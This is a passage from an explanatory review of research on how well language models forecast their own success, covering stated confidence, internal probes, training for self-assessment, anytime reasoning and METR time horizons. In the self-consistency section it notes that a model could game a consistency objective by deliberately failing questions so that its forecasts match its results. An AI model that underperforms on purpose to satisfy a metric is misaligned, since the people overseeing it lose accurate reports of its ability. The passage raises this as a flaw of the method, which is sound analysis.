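Gemini's ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would fail, but they had little effect on whether it answered. This is compatible with the consistent thresholds that Barkan and colleagues found, because a model that consistently applies a threshold close to zero will answer almost everything.

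### Guessing instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. It takes the questions that the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the percentage that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

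This rate measures abstention, which depends on more than how accurately a model forecasts its own success. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, a model with perfect forecasts should guess every time. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% even if it couldn't forecast anything. A high rate therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware of what it doesn't know, since it may have estimated a 20% chance of being right and answered anyway. Checking this requires also asking the model how likely its answer is to be right.

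### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies, using predictions of future events, a drawing game and factual questions. In the first study, 502 people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games. Each then estimated how many of that week's predictions would be right.

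| | Predictions correct | Estimated correct | Average weekly error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's estimates were significantly closer to its results than people's were to theirs, while the difference between Bard and people could have been chance. Luck alone produces large errors in the last column, because the errors are measured over single weeks. Someone who correctly gives every prediction a 60% chance of being right will still be off by about 10 points on average in a week of 14 games, so ChatGPT's error was about as small as it could be. It achieved this by giving nearly the same estimate every week, around 67%, while people's estimates ranged widely.

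On discrimination, Barkan and colleagues summarise the results of Cash and colleagues as showing that models were usually comparable to people or better.

Both people and language models tended to overestimate how well they would do on a task, but only people seemed able to adjust their estimates afterwards, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People who expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 once they had finished. People's confidence may also be more sensitive to difficulty than models' is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that when models are prompted for their confidence separately from the answer, they are less overconfident and respond to difficulty more as people do.

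People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias psychologists call the planning fallacy, but the models that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested mostly overestimated their running times. Nobody has compared people and models on the programming tasks that Barkan and colleagues used, because paying programmers to attempt hundreds of them would be far more expensive than asking people trivia questions.

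## What a language model's forecast rests on, and whether training improves it

Anyone who doubts a performance profile can check the runs behind it. When a language model says that it has a 70% chance of solving a task, there are usually no such records to check. A simple argument concludes that the number isn't about the model at all:

1. A model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its output.
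2. The model learned to generate that text from people's writing, which shows how people express confidence, not how often the model is right.
3. The number is therefore not a report on the model itself.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) make essentially this argument in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They write that if someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". All three work for a company that promotes a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument could still be right.

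The first premise is true but proves little, because a person's answer to the same question is also only speech, and it can still be informative if the person's actual ability influences it. The second premise describes ordinary training on text and may not hold for a model also trained on its own successes and failures. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the number is unaffected by anything inside the model that correlates with its success, which researchers can test.

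### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. The researchers first sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", so the best prediction for that question was two thirds. The model gave its prediction through an extra numerical output. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

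The argument above doesn't apply to P(IK), because P(IK) isn't generated text and the model learned it from how often its own answers were right. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, made well-calibrated predictions on new trivia questions. The table gives its AUROC on several tasks.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
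| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Discrimination partly transferred to new tasks, but calibration often didn't. The model trained only on trivia gave low predictions for nearly every story, and its Brier score on the stories was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Its errors on new tasks were mostly towards underconfidence, unlike those in most models' stated forecasts.

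P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question, although they hadn't trained P(IK) on prompts of that kind.

A model could learn to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows an answer, just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B got right, B's was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. The predictions did reflect something specific to each model, but the gaps were only 5 and 7 percentage points.

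### Reading a forecast from the model's activity

Researchers can also look for a forecast without training the model to make one. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights using questions where they already know whether the model succeeded. If they read the activations at the end of a question, before the model has written anything, the score is a forecast of whether the model will succeed.

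Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe of this kind for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations separately for trivia questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

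They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text-only predictor. The text-only predictor was trained on the same trivia results, but its only input was a numerical summary of each question's wording, produced by a different model. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
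| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor did slightly better than the probe, so knowing which kinds of question are hard helps a lot with forecasting. It did worse than the probe on most of the other sets, which suggests that the activations contain information about the model's ability that the wording alone doesn't provide. In one exception that the averages don't show, the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple arithmetic, higher than its probe's 0.84.

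Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. Probe scores for those questions tended to be very low, even lower than for the questions the models got wrong. The probe therefore measures something related to what the models write.

None of the three methods could predict success on word problems. Probes trained on word problems did better on other word problems, so the activations contain a signal about success on them, but in a different direction from the signal for trivia.

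In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. One of the models they studied, GPT-OSS-20B, has three reasoning settings. For each setting, they sampled five answers to every mathematics problem and trained a probe to predict whether the most common answer would be right.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Probe's AUROC | AUROC from the problem's words |
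|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe gets worse as the model reasons more. One likely reason is that more of what determines the result happens after the probe takes its reading. When Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, AUROC at the high reasoning setting recovered to 0.76. But the network was far worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates at the same setting, so it isn't clear how much of the signal remains.

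On a set of competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, probes predicted the ratings much better (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). This gives the second premise some support, since a model trained on people's writing seems to represent what people find hard more clearly than what it will get wrong. But the two kinds of difficulty differ, and probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

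GPT-OSS also wrote more reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A long chain of reasoning therefore does not reliably indicate that the model will fail.

These forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: two smaller models and the three GPT-OSS settings. For each problem, they subtracted a penalty for price from each option's predicted success and chose the option with the highest result. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost.

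### The gap between the signal and the stated number

If a probe predicts success better than the model's stated confidence does, the model has useful information that its stated confidence leaves out, and it could forecast better by using that information. If the two predict equally well, there is less reason to expect better reporting to improve the forecasts.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured this gap. On trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78, and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57. Rescaling the stated numbers couldn't close the gap, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The probe did have one advantage, since the researchers fitted it to the model's results, while the model had no such feedback when it stated its confidence.

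Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how stated confidence and actual success rate are related inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated their chance of solving each problem without solving it, and separately attempted each problem 50 times. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict the success rate from a model's internal activity and another to predict the stated confidence. The weights of the two probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions, so the activity that best predicted stated confidence was nearly unrelated to the activity that best predicted success. They also compared ten directions for each, in case single directions missed a broader overlap, and found little more overlap than random directions would have.

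Confidence was less aligned with accuracy when the model was asked for the forecast and the solution in the same reply. Miao and Ungar compared the direction from low to high confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

They then adjusted each model's activations until its stated confidence matched the probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 15 points to 4 in one model, from 35 to 3 in another and from 36 to 11 in the third. This shows that the information was available in the models, but the researchers had to connect it to the stated confidence, so the corrected number was the probe's forecast, stated by the model.

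Some connection exists without such help. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in answers it had already given. They copied the activations at the line break after an answer with low stated confidence into a run where stated confidence was high. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run stayed the same. The argument's conclusion is therefore false in this case, because the stated number depends partly on an evaluation inside the model. But the model was evaluating a finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether its forecasts also depend on an internal evaluation.

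*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined a model's internal activity just before it answered. This activity accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence, but predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model's stated confidence can therefore reflect an internal estimate and still be a poor forecast, because the estimate itself is poor.

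A model's stated confidence is also only weakly related to its internal confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared 30 models' stated confidence in their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those answers. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Many models gave almost every answer a similar high score, so their scores did little to distinguish one question from another.

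Self-knowledge can also be tested without asking a model to state a number. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* let models answer each question themselves or delegate it to a teammate, then correlated these choices with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. Most models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was 0.32. Some of that may come from surface features such as question length.

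### Training a model to assess itself

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They first sampled five answers to each problem from the original model. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

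They compared two main ways of training on these labels. In label-only fine-tuning, the model learned to output the correct label directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a short rationale and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

The decisions were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the model identifies problems to solve and problems to delegate. A perfect score is 1, and a model can't do well by always making the same choice. The table shows the results on mathematics. "Ability kept" is the model's problem-solving performance after training as a percentage of its performance before.

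| | Score before training | Score after reinforcement learning | Ability kept | Score after label-only fine-tuning | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.40 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 101.4% | 0.76 | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 100.9% | 0.73 | 84.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 101.9% | 0.30 | 2.1% |
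| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 100.8% | 0.28 | 3.0% |

Label-only fine-tuning left four of the six models almost unable to solve the problems, while reinforcement learning preserved this ability in all six. Yang and colleagues also checked individual problems, because an unchanged average could hide changes in them. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels changed, no more than the 5.4% they would expect from sampling the same model twice.

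Fine-tuning can do less damage than this. A version that updates only a small set of added weights kept nearly all of the two smallest models' ability, but scored only 0.73 and 0.62. Probes on the original models, which can't affect problem-solving, scored about 0.70. Reinforcement learning scored about 0.85 in the same comparison, so it seems to have done more than connect the model's decision to a signal that a probe could already detect.

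The scores are less impressive in one respect, because much of each model's score came from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The mathematics problems came from three benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to hard competition problems, so a model could score well just by recognising which benchmark a problem came from. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's decisions among problems from the same benchmark, which lowered the scores by only 3 to 10 points. The drop shows that the models also learned to tell problems apart within a benchmark.

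The training partly transferred to other subjects. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose to solve all 722 Python problems and scored 0.36 and 0.41. After training on mathematics or science alone, their best scores were 0.64 and 0.63. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science and 0.42 with no training.

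Yang and colleagues also tested whether the decisions reflected the model's own ability or just how hard the problems were in general. They compared the decisions on the Python problems with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The decisions correlated with the deciding model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's, but with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the deciding model's. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the small difference in P(IK), although a comparison with a model of very similar ability would be a harder test.

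A decision to solve or delegate is a coarser forecast than a probability. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a mathematics problem on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one right in five. The training will then usually teach it to accept a problem that it fails on 80% of attempts.

### Scoring forecasts against a model's own results

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency, which includes making a model's descriptions of itself agree with its behaviour. In their method for forecasts, the model first states its probability of answering a question correctly, then answers the question many times. A scoring rule compares the stated probability with the fraction of correct answers.

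The scoring rule must be "proper", meaning that the model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of success. Squared error is one such rule. If the model gets 7 of 10 answers right, a forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of zero against that rate, and a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.04. Training with such a rule would make the second premise of the sceptical argument false, because the model would learn its forecasts from how often it was right.

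Pres and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the correct answers, or the model can't tell how many of its attempts succeeded. An alternative that needs no answer key is to train the model to report how often its sampled answers agree with each other, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model. The planned experiment gave a negative result, and only a change made afterwards produced a positive one.

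A model can also make its forecasts and results agree by changing its results. A model that failed every question and always forecast 0 would get a perfect score for consistency. Pres and colleagues recognise that training for consistency alone can have useless solutions like this one, and suggest combining it with ordinary training that rewards good answers. They don't report an experiment of their own on forecasts, so it is unclear how well the combination would work.

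### Why the target moves

Training a model to forecast its success can also change how often it succeeds. Yang and colleagues collected their labels once, from the original model, and used them throughout training. Suppose 80 of 100 problems are labeled solvable, and training then reduces the model's performance to 13% of what it was. The model can now solve only about 10 of them, but if it has learned the labels perfectly, it will still choose to attempt 80.

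Something like this happened when Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science questions with labels alone. Its decisions matched the original labels more and more closely while its ability to answer the questions declined. They saw the problem only because they retested each model after training and scored its decisions against the new results, since scoring against the original labels would have made the training look successful.

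Training that improves a model can make its forecasts outdated too. If the model learns to solve problems it used to fail, training on the old labels will teach it to delegate them. Someone has to measure again after the change, as with a profile measured in advance. The proposal by Pres and colleagues would avoid old labels if developers kept sampling from the current model throughout training. With 30 samples per question, as Kadavath and colleagues used, updating the labels for 10,000 questions takes 300,000 attempts. That may be practical for trivia, but much less so for programming tasks that take an agent hours.

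A forecast can also become wrong without any further training. If GPT-OSS learned its forecasts from results at its low reasoning setting, they would underestimate its performance at the high setting.

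## Measured curves of quality against computation for language models

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B had success rates of 86.6%, 91.4% and 92.0% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. These rates are three points on a performance profile. People use this profile to choose a setting, but the model has no record of it unless someone supplies the figures.

The curve flattens quickly. Moving from low to medium removes about a third of the model's errors, while moving from medium to high removes only about 7% of the rest. The flattening may not reflect diminishing returns, because a model that already solves 91% of the problems has little room to improve. The same model might keep gaining for longer on harder problems, so this curve too is valid only for its reference distribution.

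A smooth average can hide sudden jumps in single runs, as with the one-shot algorithm whose running time varied. A model may have the wrong answer for thousands of tokens and then reach the right one.

### Interrupting a model

A reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers isn't automatically an anytime algorithm, because it may have no answer to give if it is cut off halfway. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that developers usually count a training run as a failure if it exceeds the length limit, and that this is impractical for an online service that has to return something.

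The method makes the model interruptible. When the budget runs out, a program inserts an ellipsis, an end-of-reasoning marker, and a heading for the final answer. The model then writes an answer of at most 128 tokens based on its reasoning so far. The model doesn't need to be given the budget in advance, and it can resume reasoning if more time becomes available. A busy service could use a measured curve to decide which requests to cut short.

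Qi and colleagues also argue that accuracy should never fall as the budget grows. A long chain of reasoning begins with the shorter chain the model would have had if it had been interrupted earlier. A model that was perfect at extracting the best answer could ignore everything after that point and give the same answer as before.

Real models don't always keep the right answers they find. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 problems correctly if stopped after 2,000 tokens. In the next 2,000, it finds the right answer to 10 more but replaces 15 of its right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to 55%, whereas it would have reached 70% if it had kept every right answer. The route planner could avoid this by saving the shortest route it had found, but a language model usually has no equally reliable way to tell which of its answers is best.

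Accuracy falls with longer reasoning on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for this effect, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by the details as they reasoned for longer. Because the tasks were chosen as likely to produce the effect, the results show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

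### Training a model to answer sooner

A measured profile normally describes an algorithm that stays the same. Qi and colleagues instead train the model to improve the profile itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the answer at the end of the reasoning. Their objective averages the scores that the model would get at several budgets:

J = E[ Σ_j P_j r(x, z_j) ]

Here x is the question, z_j is the model's reasoning cut off at budget b_j, and r is the probability that the model's answer at that point is correct. P_j is the weight on that budget, which can represent the chance that someone will interrupt the model there. If the budgets are evenly spaced and have equal weights, maximising J roughly maximises the area under the profile.

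Suppose the budgets are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, with equal weights. A run that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and keeps it scores 0, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. A run that reaches it after 7,000 tokens averages 0.25. Training on the final answer alone would reward both runs equally.

The intermediate scores also help show which part of the reasoning was useful. The method credits each stretch with the rewards that come after it, then subtracts a baseline. Early in a run, the baseline depends mostly on how well other attempts at the same question did. Later it depends mostly on the run's own earlier scores, with recent ones counting more. Take the run that succeeded after 3,000 tokens. If the baseline used only the run's own earlier scores, each counting half as much as the next, the stretch from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would get a credit of 0.75 and the next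 stretch only 0.17. The later stretch gets little credit because the model has already found the answer.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,315 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks at 32 budgets from 0 to 8,000 tokens. At every budget, it did better than a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its reasoning was also shorter on average, even when it was allowed all 8,000 tokens. Penalising long answers shortened the reasoning too, but reduced accuracy and made training unstable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across the four training budgets improved by up to about 5 percentage points, but accuracy at the full budget varied too much to rank the methods clearly.

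Some of the improvement came from training the model to write better answers from unfinished reasoning. When Qi and colleagues added only this training to GRPO, accuracy rose clearly, especially when averaged over the budgets. A low score at a small budget can therefore mean the model hasn't solved the problem yet, or that it can't write a good answer from what it has worked out so far.

### Charging a model for its reasoning

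The area under the profile gives no direct penalty for using more tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, include one in a method they call RaM. They start from the value of computation, which for a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost(c)

and replace it with a reward for a whole chain of reasoning:

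R = log π(y | x, z) − log π(y | x) − γ l(z)

Here y is the correct answer to question x, z is the reasoning and l(z) is its length in tokens. The first term is the log probability that the model gives the correct answer after reasoning, and the second is the same quantity without reasoning. The constant γ sets the penalty per token.

Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly without reasoning. A chain of 100 tokens that raises this to 80% has a reward of log 4 − 1, or 0.39. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it to 90% has a reward of −0.50. The extra 100 tokens improve the model's chances, but by too little to offset the added penalty.

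The two formulas have the same structure, but an agent calculates the value of computation as an expectation before it computes. De Sabbata and colleagues calculate R after the model has written its reasoning, and they need the correct answer to do so. R is therefore available only during training. Training teaches the model when to write more without requiring it to predict what the extra reasoning will achieve, so the model resembles an agent with stored stopping instructions more than one with a performance profile.

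The reward covers the whole chain, so it can credit an early step that is useful only because of later ones, which the one-step rule misses. But *Learning to select computations* defines the value of a computation assuming the agent continues optimally, while R depends on whatever the model wrote next.

Because of the logarithm, equal proportional gains also earn equal rewards. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% earns the same reward as raising it from 45% to 90%, although the second produces 45 times as many additional correct answers.

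To train the model, De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards for that question, and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this five times, gradually increasing the training set to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. Because this method compares the four chains only with each other, it can keep a chain with a negative reward. If the model already had an 80% chance of answering correctly, a 100-token chain that raised it to 90% would have a reward of −0.88. An agent following the value of computation would answer at once, but the method would still keep this chain if the other three had lower rewards.

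The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. STaR is an earlier method that trains on reasoning that led to correct answers, regardless of length.

| | Rescaled accuracy | Tokens written before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 0 |
| Reasoning from examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| RaM | 50.1% | 171 |

The saving in tokens is clearer than the gain in accuracy, because the 95% confidence intervals for the accuracy of STaR and RaM overlap. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. RaM reached 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens, while reasoning from examples in the prompt reached 56.4% with 254 tokens.

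De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the original model could answer immediately from those it couldn't, to check whether token savings came from shortening every chain equally. All the methods produced shorter chains on the easier questions. RaM increased the difference, with reductions of up to 50% for the smaller model. This suggests that the model trained with RaM learned something about which questions need reasoning, although it doesn't output an explicit forecast.

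### Dividing a budget among questions

*Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) describes a system that predicts the distribution of rewards for a given input and computation budget, then gives more computation to the inputs where the predicted benefit is largest. The prediction is a probabilistic performance profile for a single input, and dividing the budget among inputs is a form of deliberation scheduling.

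One application of these curves is deciding how many answers to sample for each question before another program picks the best. Suppose there are three questions, and each sampled answer has a 90% chance of being right for the first, 20% for the second and 0% for the third. If the program always recognises a right answer, k samples succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for one sample. Two samples for each question would give 1.35 correct answers on average. Moving the third question's two samples to the second would raise the average to 1.58, because sampling more answers to the third can't help.

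The paper's other application chooses between a procedure that uses less computation and a more accurate one that uses more. Across programming, mathematics and dialogue tasks, adaptive allocation reduced computation by up to 50% without lowering quality, or improved quality by up to 10% for the same computation. The savings depend on the mix of questions, because there would be little reason to treat equally difficult questions differently.

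This kind of prediction is more useful for setting a budget than a forecast of how long a task will take. A model that correctly predicts it will finish in 15 minutes may still be unable to predict how good its answer would be after 5. *AgentTime* tested only forecasts of the time to finish, in minutes rather than tokens. Counting tokens would remove the effect of a slower service but leave out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools.

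### Success and the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a different kind of curve, which relates an agent's success rate on tasks to the time those tasks take people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human completion time at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

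P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. For example, with a horizon of 2 hours and β = 0.86, an agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes and 23% of those that take 8 hours.

The time on this curve measures task difficulty, not the model's running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions. METR doesn't report exact running times because they vary so much with the service and the agent's setup.

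A performance profile shows how results change with computation on a fixed kind of problem, whereas METR's curve shows how they change across problems when the agent has a limit on computation that should be large enough. METR's curve can help someone decide whether to give an agent a job, but it doesn't show when to stop the agent or what the agent would achieve with half the tokens.

The horizon is also only a rough guide to any single job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% would be about right on average for these tasks, but wrong by 50 percentage points for about two-thirds of them.

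### How far the horizons can be trusted

Horizons have grown rapidly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

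The figures for the strongest models are uncertain because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of them. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update added much longer tasks.

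The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

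A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty. For the AI systems, difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement in a model can therefore produce a large jump in its horizon within that range, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

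### Different work, different curves

OpenAI's figures for its own research look much less impressive than a horizon of a working week. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

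The average changes with the mix, as it did with the route planner's coarse and detailed maps, so a manager would need the separate rates to predict the agents' success on a new project.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with the horizons that METR's trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon is 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work. A similar comparison for Google gives a factor of 41. Naam concludes that the forecasts badly overestimate what agents can do in practice. The comparison is indirect because Naam estimates the METR horizons from another index of model ability rather than measuring them.

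Both sets of figures can still be correct for their own tasks, but using one curve to predict performance on the other's tasks would be a mistake. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming, machine learning and security problems with success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people assess the whole result. OpenAI's figures come from work its researchers chose to delegate, which isn't a random sample of all research tasks either.

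METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The model and its tools

A model's name isn't enough to predict its score, because the same model can get very different results on the same tasks with different setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

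Such differences can arise from settings that leave the model itself unchanged. In an earlier result, OpenAI found that two such settings improved both the score and the efficiency of GPT-5.6 on the same test. One kept the model's previous reasoning available as it continued, and the other compacted its history so that more of the relevant information would fit.

METR's measurements also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages how it uses them. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold and fixes problems that cause spurious failures. It later checks whether the model had enough tokens. The resulting curve applies to the model with that scaffold and token budget, much as a profile measured in seconds applies to an algorithm on a particular computer. A company that uses a different scaffold needs to measure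 again, or at least check the curve against a sample of its own tasks.

### Estimating accuracy from a few examples

A small sample may be enough for a useful check. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, compared two estimates of a model's accuracy on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. One was the model's average confidence in its answers. The other was its success rate on 1, 4, 16 or 64 questions with known answers, which they tested against its accuracy on the remaining questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

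| | Average confidence | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5 | 34.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.9 | 26.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

For two of the models, four examples gave a better estimate of accuracy than the model's confidence in hundreds of answers. The third model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, and even 16 examples did not give a better estimate. Each time the number of examples quadrupled, the error of the estimate from examples roughly halved, as sampling theory predicts. With four examples and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone produces an average error of about 19 percentage points.

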